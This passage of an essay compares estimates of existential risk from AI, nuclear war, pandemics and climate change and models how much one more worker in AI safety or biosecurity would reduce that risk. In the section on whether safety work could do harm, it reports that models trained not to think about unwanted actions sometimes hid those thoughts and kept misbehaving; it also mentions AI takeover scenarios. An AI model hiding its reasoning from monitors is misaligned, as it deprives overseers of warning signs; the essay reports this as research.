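Climate change is harder to place because so few sources include it. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong covered all four risks in a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Aird lists their estimates of the chance of extinction, or of a civilisational collapse without recovery, within 100 years as 0.01% for climate change, 0.005% for nuclear war and 0 to 10% for AI. For synthetic biology, Aird gives 0.0001%, a fiftieth of the nuclear figure, while Williams gives 0.01%, the same as for climate change. One of the two has probably miscopied the estimate, since mistaking a fraction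 for a percentage would produce this hundredfold gap.

Shares can also change quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* compares the tournament with Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Between the summers of 2022 and 2023, the Metaculus forecast for an AI catastrophe this century rose from 6% to 15%, and the forecast for a catastrophe of any kind rose from 30% to 38%, so AI's share rose from about a fifth to about two fifths within a year. The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. But when the institute called back a few participants in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

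### Which catastrophe, and by when?

Nuclear war is the risk whose share depends most on what counts as a catastrophe. It accounts for 7% of the superforecasters' extinction risk but 44% of their catastrophe risk. Ord thinks there is about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within 100 years, and only a 0.1% chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that a full-scale nuclear war would do so. They combine Ord's 5% with 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics to get a total of about 17%. Nuclear war's share is then nearly 30%, compared with 0.6% in Ord's own table. (It should be somewhat lower, because they left out pandemics that would kill 5 billion people without being existential catastrophes.)

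Extinction is also a narrower category than existential catastrophe. The tournament's extinction estimates leave out outcomes that Ord counts, such as a permanent collapse with survivors, or AI systems taking permanent control and leaving billions of people alive without any say in their future. The tournament's numbers are therefore likely to be too low as estimates of existential risk, probably by a different amount for each cause.

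The end date matters as well. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* give medians for three dates:

| Extinction by the end of | AI: superforecasters | Nuclear: superforecasters | AI: specialists | Nuclear: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
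| 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 3% | 0.55% |

In 2022, the superforecasters considered nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but only a fifth as likely by 2100. The 2100 shares alone are therefore a poor guide for someone who expects to work for ten years and cares mainly about what happens in those years.

The difference between Ord's end date of 2120 and the tournament's of 2100 matters much less. If Ord's 10% risk from AI were spread evenly over the century, about 8 of those 10 percentage points would fall within the 78 years the tournament covered.

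### One catastrophe under two headings

Some disasters could be counted under either AI risk or biological or nuclear risk, and the tournament gave forecasters no obvious reason to choose just one. For example, a terrorist might design a virus with the help of an AI system, or two nuclear powers might go to war because one feared the other's lead in AI. Hadshar reports that teams listed bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might cause extinction. Some nuclear forecasters also named advanced AI as a source of uncertainty about nuclear war.

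Double counting of this kind may explain why the biorisk experts were much more worried than the superforecasters about extinction from engineered pathogens, yet gave a median forecast of zero bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. Williams suggests, as one possibility, that the experts were thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen on purpose, which might not fit the question about states or the one about non-state actors.

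Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and both figures include the same 1% chance of an AI-designed pandemic. The total is then 12%, because the shared 1% counts only once. AI's share of the total is 83% and the pandemic share is 25%, which add up to more than 100%. If we count the shared 1% only under AI, the pandemic share falls to 17%, even though the risk of a pandemic is the same.

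Someone choosing a job can rightly count an AI-designed pandemic as both an AI risk and a biotechnology risk if people in both fields could prevent it. An AI researcher might stop it by making models refuse to help, and a biosecurity researcher by making the necessary DNA harder to buy. But their effects can't simply be added together, because preventing the same disaster twice achieves no more than preventing it once. An estimator who includes this pandemic in biosecurity's share of the risk should also add the AI researchers working to stop it to biosecurity's headcount, so that both figures cover the same problem.

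Climate change raises a similar problem, because much of its danger may come from making other disasters more likely. Ord's 0.1% covers existential catastrophe from climate change itself. When an interviewer asked about the wider effects of climate change, Ord guessed that a century without it would have between 0.1 and 1 percentage points less existential risk, though this is Aird's reading of a loosely worded answer. At the top of that range, climate change would account for 6% of Ord's total instead of 0.6%. However, most of the extra 5.4% of the total is presumably already in the table under nuclear war and other headings, so adding it to the climate line would count it twice.

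### Why trust either group?

Superforecasters have a forecasting record in their favor, and they may be less prone to groupthink than people who work in one field. They also did better at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers. In both groups, those who did best on this measure tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave AI a median 0.24% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall.

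However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small community, and many have discussed forecasts together for years, so the advantage may reflect familiarity more than accuracy. Their record also covers questions that resolve within about two years, and success on those may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

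The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so it probably attracted experts who were already worried, though specialists can also claim to know more about the subject. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts who joined were graduate students. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually concerned about AI, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with.

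The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 shorter-run questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall. That weakens the superforecasters' main claim, but it does not vindicate the specialists, since their knowledge apparently gave them no advantage.

Very small estimates deserve extra caution, whoever gives them. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds (such as 1 in 10,000) gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, as an institute employee argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, but nobody had tested by how much. An error far smaller than six orders of magnitude would be enough to reverse the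 superforecasters' ranking of nuclear war and engineered pathogens.

### Why they did not converge

Forecasters with low estimates for AI stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. They also expected humans to defend themselves. Those with high estimates replied that an AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once, and that work on safety was falling behind. On nuclear war, forecasters disagreed mainly about how much weight to give Cold War near misses and whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter, a long period of cold and failed harvests.

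*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Some participants blamed the format. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as when AI would become dangerous. Others recalled hastily written notes and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

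A better format might not have narrowed the disagreement much. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* describes a later project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in the view of Karger, the institute's research director, came to understand each other's arguments well, but they converged very little. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the most useful question they found could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

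Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive does not seem to be the main reason for the gap. Both groups in the later project gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. In a survey after the original tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose to 1%, and the AI experts' rose to 6%, so the gap remained.

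Timing explains more of the disagreement, because the sceptics mostly expected the danger to come later. The concerned group put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Karger also sees evidence that people differ more generally in how fragile they think the world is. In the original tournament, people who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war too. Such pessimism raises every estimate, so it affects the total more than the shares.

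The two groups agreed more about where to send people than about how large the risks were. When the institute asked how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share, according to Hadshar. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. But in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less money overall but was more underfunded at the margin.

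## What would one more person do about AI risk?

AI is the largest of the four risks in most tables, but the value of one more worker also depends on how many people are already trying to reduce the risk. There are probably only between one thousand and a few thousand. The count depends on who is considered to be working on AI risk, and this alone can change the estimated value of a newcomer about threefold.

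### How many people already work on it?

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated for 80,000 Hours that about 400 full-time equivalents worked directly on the problem, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters did technical research on making AI systems safe, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. Hilton excluded people still training for this work and people who might lower AI risk indirectly, for example by making war between great powers less likely. Perhaps 800 more people worked in complementary roles, with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

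The figure of 400 combines three estimates from different lists of organisations. Two were about 350 people and the third was about 680. Hilton spent roughly two days on this and doubted that more time would help much, because a lot of the uncertainty was about what should count.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, estimates that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers (FTEs) by September 2025. About 600 did technical work and 500 did governance, policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese listed organisations and guessed the number of FTEs at each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. His technical list includes 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

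Readers found likely undercounts and overcounts. One thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another pointed out that a list of safety organisations misses university researchers who do the same work without calling it safety. The list also counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

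Another reader noticed that the new count had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the current total might also be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed the revisions to a longer list of organisations and a simpler model, which counts each organisation at its present size from the year it was founded. So some of the apparent growth from 400 to 1,100 may be due to better counting.

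80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and tens work on many other AI risks. Alignment means giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, and control means preventing a system with the wrong goals from doing damage. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks of all kinds. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands.

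| Source | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton, January 2023 | People working directly on existential risk from AI | 400 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Workers at known AI safety organisations | 1,100 |
| 80,000 Hours, ranking of problems | People working on alignment and control | around 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, profile of power-seeking AI | People working on any major AI risk | a few thousand |
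| Todd | People working on misalignment | thousands |

(80,000 Hours also mentions a figure of under 10,000, but that is the number of researchers working on frontier AI, not the number trying to make it safe.)

Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. If technical staff kept growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%, as McAleese's models suggest, the 1,100 would have grown to about 1,400 by September 2026.

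Few of these people work on alignment. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, point out that much of the field does less direct work, such as testing what AI systems can do, assessing risks, designing controls or developing policy. They do not claim that this is a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. An estimate that counted only alignment researchers would also have to count only the part of the risk that alignment research addresses.

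### Three rough models

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum used three models to estimate how many microdooms one more career in AI safety would avert. The post called the models extremely naive and assumed that the existential risk from AI was above 20%.

One model uses logarithmic returns. It supposes that a workforce of some ideal size, *M*, would lower the risk by *A* in absolute terms. If *N* people work in the field now, one more career lowers the risk by about

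*A* / (*N* × ln *M*)

The post set *N* at 350, *M* at 100,000 and *A* at 20 percentage points, and got 49 microdooms. The result depends heavily on *N*, which has grown since then:

| People already in the field | Microdooms averted by one more career |
|---|---|
| 350 | 49 |
| 1,100 | 16 |
| 3,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 |

The estimate depends much less on the guess about the field's ideal size, *M*. McAleese has suggested elsewhere that a few thousand people might be just about enough, judging by projects such as the Human Genome Project, which had roughly 3,000 researchers. Lowering *M* from 100,000 to 3,000 raises the estimate for a field of 1,100 people only from 16 to 23.

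Less obviously, the curve assumes that the first 350 people have already removed half of the 20 points, because it starts from a field of almost nobody. Someone who doubts that the early field achieved anything like this much could assume that all 20 points are still to come. The 351st person would then avert about 101 microdooms. Oddly, a poor record so far makes the next worker look twice as good, because *A* stays fixed. A sceptic would presumably lower *A* as well.

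In the linear model, growth from 350 to 10,000 people would reduce AI risk by 10 percentage points, with everyone contributing equally. Each person would therefore avert about 10 microdooms. The model does not account for diminishing returns.

In the remaining model, the 350 people already in the field are assumed to have removed 10 points between them, with a tenth of them accounting for nine tenths of the effect. The model uses a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large values make up most of the total. The mean is 286 microdooms per person, but the median is 31. Even a person at the 90th percentile is below the mean, at 269.

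These are average effects, because the model divides up what the field has already achieved. Under the logarithmic model, the average effect per person is ln *N* times the marginal effect, or 5.9 times for a field of 350. Dividing by 5.9 reduces the mean from 286 to 49, which matches the logarithmic estimate for the next worker, and the median from 31 to about 5. Because the median is so much lower, a typical newcomer may achieve far less than the mean.

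The post concluded that another AI safety professional averts at least one microdoom whichever model is right. With the post's inputs, the logarithmic model supports this until the field has about 17,000 people. But the conclusion depends on there being 10 or 20 percentage points of risk to remove. Even if an ideal workforce could remove all of the 0.38% risk that the superforecasters estimated, one more career in a field of 1,100 people would avert only 0.3 microdooms.

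### What difference does the size of the risk make?

The formula from 80,000 Hours' framework, with its correction for the first newcomer, allows the same comparison for other estimates of the risk. This table assumes that doubling the workforce, for as long as a career lasts, would remove 5% of the risk:

| Chance of catastrophe from AI | 1,100 workers | 3,000 workers | 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
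| 0.38% (superforecasters, extinction) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 3% (AI experts, extinction) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10% (Ord) | 6.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 25% (Samotsvety, 2022) | 16 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

The figures show how many microdooms one more career would avert. They vary by a factor of 66 depending on the risk assumed, but only by a factor of three, or nine at the extreme, depending on the assumed current workforce.

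The 5% is the weakest input. The logarithmic model above implies a similar figure, 1.2 percentage points per doubling or 6% of a 20% risk, but both figures are guesses. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some people think it is virtually impossible to reduce the risk without stopping all AI development. If they are right, doubling technical research would remove almost none of the risk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, most respondents considered alignment harder than other problems in AI, yet 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Both answers could be right, because extra work on a hard problem can still help when few people are working on it.

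### Correcting an average

Jordan Taylor built an earlier model in 2022, a table of the expected value of an AI safety career under several sets of opinions. Taylor found that the career looked extremely valuable unless someone confidently held three beliefs at once: that the field would be well staffed, that its work would very probably be useless, and that humanity would probably go extinct soon anyway.

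This was the table that drew the objection about average and marginal effects. Taylor responded by adding a correction based on a question: how much would the field achieve if it were half the size? The correction assumes that each extra person's contribution decays exponentially as the field grows. If half the people would achieve a fraction *h* of the total, and *q* = (1 − *h*) / *h*, the next person's effect as a share of the average is

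−2 × ln *q* × *q*² / (1 − *q*²)

If half the people in a field would achieve 60% of what the whole field does, the next person adds about 65% as much as the average person. If half would achieve 80%, the next person adds 18% as much, and if half would achieve 90%, 5%. People may find it easier to guess what half a field would achieve than what the 1,101st worker would add, but a modest difference in that guess can change the result by a factor of ten.

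Much of the value in Taylor's table comes from the enormous number of people who might live in the future. That number matters when comparing AI safety with, say, treating malaria, but it cancels out when comparing AI safety with biosecurity or nuclear work if each would save the same future. A commenter therefore warned against using the table to choose AI alignment over other work for the long-term future, and Taylor agreed that the table did not compare them.

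### The $5.1 million calculator

The Pennsylvania student's calculator goes further than either earlier attempt, because it allows for a short career and for replaceability. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* combines these main inputs:

| Input | Default value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Relative reduction in that chance per doubling of cumulative research | 5% |
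| The student's output, allowing for inexperience | 1.7 researcher-years |
| The whole field's output | about 15,000 researcher-years |
| Share of the student's work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through donations | $4,000 |

Most of the 90 billion are people not yet born. The student assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI would end humanity, which gives 165 billion expected births. The student then halved this, assuming that only half of AI catastrophes would be permanent, and added the 8 billion people now alive to get about 90 billion.

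In the calculator, the career is worth as much as $13.6 million in donations to the charities that GiveWell recommends. The student then reduced the value of a donation to 74% of the original, because AI might soon cure diseases and end poverty anyway, or might soon kill the people whom the donation had saved. Matching the career would therefore take $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year over 3.6 working years.

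At $4,000 per life, $13.6 million represents 3,400 lives. Dividing by the 90 billion people at stake, the career lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 0.04 in a million, or 0.04 microdooms. The logarithmic model's estimate of 16 microdooms is about 400 times larger, and much of the difference comes from the 0.75%.

Replacing that mistaken figure with Samotsvety's actual forecast of 25% makes the estimates about 33 times larger, or roughly $170 million a year and 1.3 in a million for the career. Without the deduction for replaceability, the career figure would be 4.2 in a million. The short career and the work others will do before AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives help explain the rest of the gap.

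Not all of the student's other results follow from the inputs. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 0.75% to the superforecasters' 0.38% should reduce $5.1 million to about $2.6 million, close to the roughly $2.5 million the student reports. But the student also reports that lowering the reduction per doubling from 5% to 3% brings the result down to $1 million. That change should give about $3.1 million, or about $1.6 million when combined with the lower chance of catastrophe. A reduction of 1% per doubling would give $1 million.

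The calculator may also overstate the marginal effect by using an average. Its inputs yield $13.6 million only if the whole field removes about 15% of the risk, or roughly three doublings at 5% each. If the student receives a proportional share of that reduction, the result is an average effect. Under logarithmic returns, the next researcher-year would achieve about half as much.

The student acknowledges that the 30% for replaceability is a judgement. The evidence for it is that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of researchers who enter the field grows 1.25-fold. This could just as well be evidence that each beginner is easier to replace. Many research fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so a rejected applicant is probably often almost as good as the one who got the place. Experienced researchers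 who can supervise beginners are scarcer.

Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought it would be more useful to compare AI safety with other work for the long-term future than with GiveWell's charities. The student replied that the same calculator could cover pandemics and nuclear war by changing the probability, the reduction per doubling and the personal contribution. Given the uncertainty, the student would recommend acting on the result only if one career came out perhaps five times better than another.

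### Could the work do harm?

Each of these estimates treats safety work as lowering the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, commented on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* that the whole difficulty is making one's effect positive. In his view, even worthless research does harm by taking up attention, and people who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

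Dickens believes that past safety research did harm by helping companies commercialise AI. Dickens also suggested that work on making today's models behave well may crowd out research that matters more for systems far beyond human ability.

Some safety methods can also hide the problem they are meant to solve. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI researchers found that models trained not to think about unwanted actions sometimes hid those thoughts and kept misbehaving. A company that relied on the models' visible reasoning would lose a warning sign and could be less safe than before.

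The student suggested assigning a probability to harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each doubling of safety staff lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8% instead of 10%. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the expected value is the original value multiplied by 1 − 2*h*, where *h* is the probability of harm. A 30% chance of harm therefore leaves 40% of the original value, and a 50% chance leaves none.

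Another commenter pointed out that Rethink Priorities' software already includes such a calculation for a small project on AI misalignment. By default, it gives the project a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If the project does have an effect, the chance that it is good is set at 70%.

On this approach, a moderate chance of harm matters less than the disagreement about the size of the risk. The chance of harm changes the decision only if harm is nearly as likely as benefit, or would be much larger. Yudkowsky seems to think that safety work roughly meets this condition, so assuming a 10% chance of harm in the model would not answer the objection.

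Dickens advised that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past work did harm and how to avoid doing the same. This seems right if people can tell harmful projects from useful ones in advance, since a careful newcomer can then do better than the field's average. If they can't, even a newcomer with a good theory faces roughly the average chance of doing harm.

### How do short timelines change the value of a newcomer?

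In a February 2026 survey of 59 people from organisations working on existential risk and AI safety, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AGI would exist by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Most of these people had chosen to work on these risks, so they probably expect AGI sooner than AI researchers in general do.

Short timelines leave a newcomer fewer years in which to contribute. They also leave everyone else fewer years, which makes each year of work a larger part of the total. The 5% estimate refers to doublings of *cumulative* effort, so we can calculate the balance between these two effects. If the field will have done *K* worker-years of research by the time AGI arrives, one more worker-year lowers the risk by about

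*r* × *s* / (*K* × ln 2)

where *r* is the risk and *s* is the share solved per doubling.

Suppose the field has done 5,000 worker-years so far, which is about right if it has 1,100 people and has long been growing by 25% a year. Suppose also that this growth continues, that the risk is 10%, and that each doubling of cumulative effort removes 5% of it:

| Years until AGI | Field's total worker-years by then | Microdooms averted by someone who starts now | Microdooms averted by someone who starts in three years |
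|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9,800 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 15,300 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 23,800 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 46,600 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 142,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The work of someone who can start immediately is worth nearly as much if AGI is three years away as if it is five years away, and more than if it is ten years away. Long timelines lower the value because so many other people will have joined the field by then. Very short timelines are much worse for a student who still needs three years of education, whose work is worth the most if AGI is about seven years away.

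These figures are lower than the 6.6 microdooms in the earlier table because they include the work of people who have yet to join. They also use a 10% risk throughout. If AGI is more dangerous when it arrives early, because people have had less time to prepare, short timelines would make current work more valuable than these figures show.

The student's assumption that a safety career ends when AGI arrives may be too strict. 80,000 Hours describes scenarios in which AI takes 10 to 20 years to transform the economy, and people could still affect how safely that happened. A career that continued through such a period would be useful for longer, though perhaps in quite different jobs.

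### What if AI does the safety research?

AI companies already use AI extensively in their own research. How this affects a newcomer depends on whether AI makes people more productive or works without them.

Suppose people do 10,000 more worker-years of safety research before AGI, on top of the 5,000 already done. One worker-year is then 1/15,000 of the total. If AI tools made every future researcher ten times as productive, the total would rise to the equivalent of 105,000 worker-years, and one person's year would count as ten of them, or 1/10,500 of the total. That person's year would therefore be worth about 40% more than it would be without the tools.

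If AI systems did another million worker-years of equally good research on their own, the same person's year would be about a millionth of the total and worth nearly 70 times less. A million is a plausible number. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of such engineers.

Those systems might not do honest and useful safety research. Nguyen and Barnett write that many people are trying to align current and next-generation models so that these can help align later ones. If automated research is trustworthy only when people have first solved this problem, the last few years of human work could determine whether the million worker-years have any value. A newcomer who contributed to that human work would then achieve much more than a millionth of the total. But people at the meeting linked to the February 2026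 survey disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

Automation may affect beginners sooner than experts. Progress in AI is already shifting demand towards experienced researchers. Fellowships will probably train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than the 2025 count of everyone in the field. A beginner who expects to do routine experiments may therefore compete with both other graduates and AI systems.

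### Which AI risks have the fewest workers?

A newcomer may be most useful outside the crowded parts of the field. The February 2026 respondents rated whether areas of work should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from seizing power with AI averaged +0.78, while work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. On misaligned AI, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources and the others towards fewer.

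One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that promoted work on human takeover. The survey is therefore weak evidence of a consensus, but the headcounts give some independent support for working on human takeover. Suppose 1,000 people work on a 10% risk from misaligned AI and 50 people work on a 1% risk that a small group uses AI to seize permanent power. If doubling the number of people working on either risk would remove the same share of it, one more person would achieve twice as much on the smaller risk.

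## What would one more person do about engineered pandemics?

Estimates for engineered pandemics usually start from money, because large public budgets pay for most of the work against infectious disease, while estimates for AI risk mostly start from a count of researchers. Someone choosing a job has to convert those dollars into years of work. The value of one more worker then depends heavily on whether they join a vast public health programme or a field of fewer than 200 specialists.

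### Three guesses at the risk

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the chance of human extinction from biological weapons in three ways. The simplest reuses the 2008 conference survey, taking its 2% for engineered pandemics as the top of a range and its 0.05% for natural pandemics as the bottom, although the lower figure is not about weapons.

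Another estimate starts from research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

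The remaining estimate extends a pattern in the history of terrorism and war, where deaths roughly follow a power law: each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by a constant factor. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, the factor is about three. If the pattern held up to 5 billion deaths, about 14 attacks in a million would be that large. If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of that size leads to extinction, the extinction risk is 14 in 100,000 per century. A similar calculation for war gives 5 in 100,000. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the recorded attacks and wars. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that the paper cites, only one killed anybody, and it killed five people.

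| Method | Chance of extinction per century | In microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 0.05% to 2% | 500 to 20,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 1.6 to 80 |
| Power law for terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% | 50 to 140 |

(The last row should probably be a sum and not a range, since terrorism and war are separate dangers. Together they come to about 190 microdooms.)

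The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the two lower methods conservative because both rely on history and leave out the main concern, that future technology could make terrible weapons much easier to build. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is higher than any in the table.

### From dollars to worker-years

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based the cost of reducing the risk on a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They estimated that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed, without data, that it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1% in relative terms, since anyone who built a weapon capable of causing extinction would probably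 design it to defeat medical countermeasures.

The two researchers mainly wanted to know whether biosecurity money is better spent on preventing extinction than on preventing small attacks. The $250 billion figure does not affect that comparison, because a cheaper programme would make both uses look better. They also thought much cheaper ways of reducing the extreme risks probably exist. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the best available project, though later writers have used it as a price for reducing the risk.

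A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum treated $250 billion as too pessimistic and, without new evidence, used $25 billion for the same 1% reduction. It used that figure only to estimate the cost of reducing nuclear risk. Its best guess for biological risk, $1,000 per life saved, implies about $2.4 billion, partly because it also counts lives saved in smaller pandemics.

At 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 per worker-year, $25 billion buys 250,000 worker-years. If these remove 1% of the risk between them, each removes 4 in 100 million of it. With Ord's estimate of the risk, one worker-year therefore lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by

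(1/30) × 0.01 / 250,000 ≈ 1.3 in a billion

or 0.0013 microdooms. A 30-year career would avert 0.04. With the original $250 billion, the figures are 0.00013 for a worker-year and 0.004 for a career.

One more career in AI safety would avert an estimated 6.6 microdooms, assuming Ord's 10% risk and 1,100 people in the field. That is 165 times the figure for a career in biosecurity if reducing biological risk by 1% costs $25 billion, and 1,650 times if it costs $250 billion. It is also about 5,000 times the 0.0013 figure, but that figure covers only one year of biosecurity work.

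Ord's larger risk for AI explains only a factor of three. The rest comes from differences between the programmes assumed in the two estimates. At $100,000 a year, $250 billion pays for about 83,000 careers. If 83,000 people joined the 1,100 in AI safety, and each doubling of the workforce removed 5% of the risk, they would remove about 31% of it, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a 1% reduction in biological risk for the same money. The average newcomer to AI safety would avert only 0.38 microdooms, about an eighteenth of what the first would. Multiplying 3, 31 and 18 gives roughly the factor of 1,650.

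So the biosecurity figure is an average over an enormous expansion of ordinary health services, most of which would do little against a weapon designed to defeat medicine. The AI figure is the effect of adding one more person to a small field, based on a generous guess about what that field can do. Neither calculation shows that biosecurity work is hundreds of times less useful than AI work.

### How much effort is there already?

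Public spending on biosecurity is large. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the United States spent an estimated $17 billion on biodefence in 2019 and will spend $27 billion in 2026. Worldwide, about $130 billion a year goes to preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks.

Much less of this spending helps against the worst pandemics. In its ranking of world problems, 80,000 Hours estimates that pandemic prevention receives $1 billion a year from philanthropy, and that total spending aimed at worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion. Gregory Lewis, who wrote an earlier profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, adjusted total spending of several billion dollars for how useful the work was against global catastrophes, and arrived at the equivalent of about $1 billion a year. Most of that comes from projects with other aims that happen to help.

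The number of specialists is tiny by comparison. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and now leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst-case scenarios. A 2026 forum post, *If you're agentic work in biosecurity*, gives a figure of around 160. This excludes people who work on biosecurity for only part of their job, but includes everyone at organisations focused on existential biological risk, even staff who care more about ordinary outbreaks. The two estimates may differ as much because of their definitions as because the field grew.

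At $100,000 per worker-year, $1 billion a year is equivalent to 10,000 workers and $10 billion to 100,000. The same formula that gave 6.6 microdooms for AI, again with 5% of the risk removed per doubling, gives these results for one more career:

| Chance of catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 160 workers | 10,000 workers | 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (superforecasters, extinction) | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.00007 |
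| 1% (biorisk experts, extinction) | 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 3.3% (Ord) | 15 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Counting only specialists makes a newcomer look about 60 times more valuable than counting everything in Lewis's adjusted $1 billion does. Doubling the number of specialists would add only 1.6% to Lewis's total, so the first column is justified only if they do something that the wider effort does not.

### Work that the large budgets leave undone

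Health services usually notice an outbreak when people fall ill. A pathogen that spread for months or years before causing symptoms, as HIV does, could infect much of the world undetected. Specialists therefore sequence all the genetic material in samples such as municipal wastewater and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. SecureBio, a non-profit, is developing this approach in the United States. A new employee at SecureBio might improve the software or set up sampling in another city.

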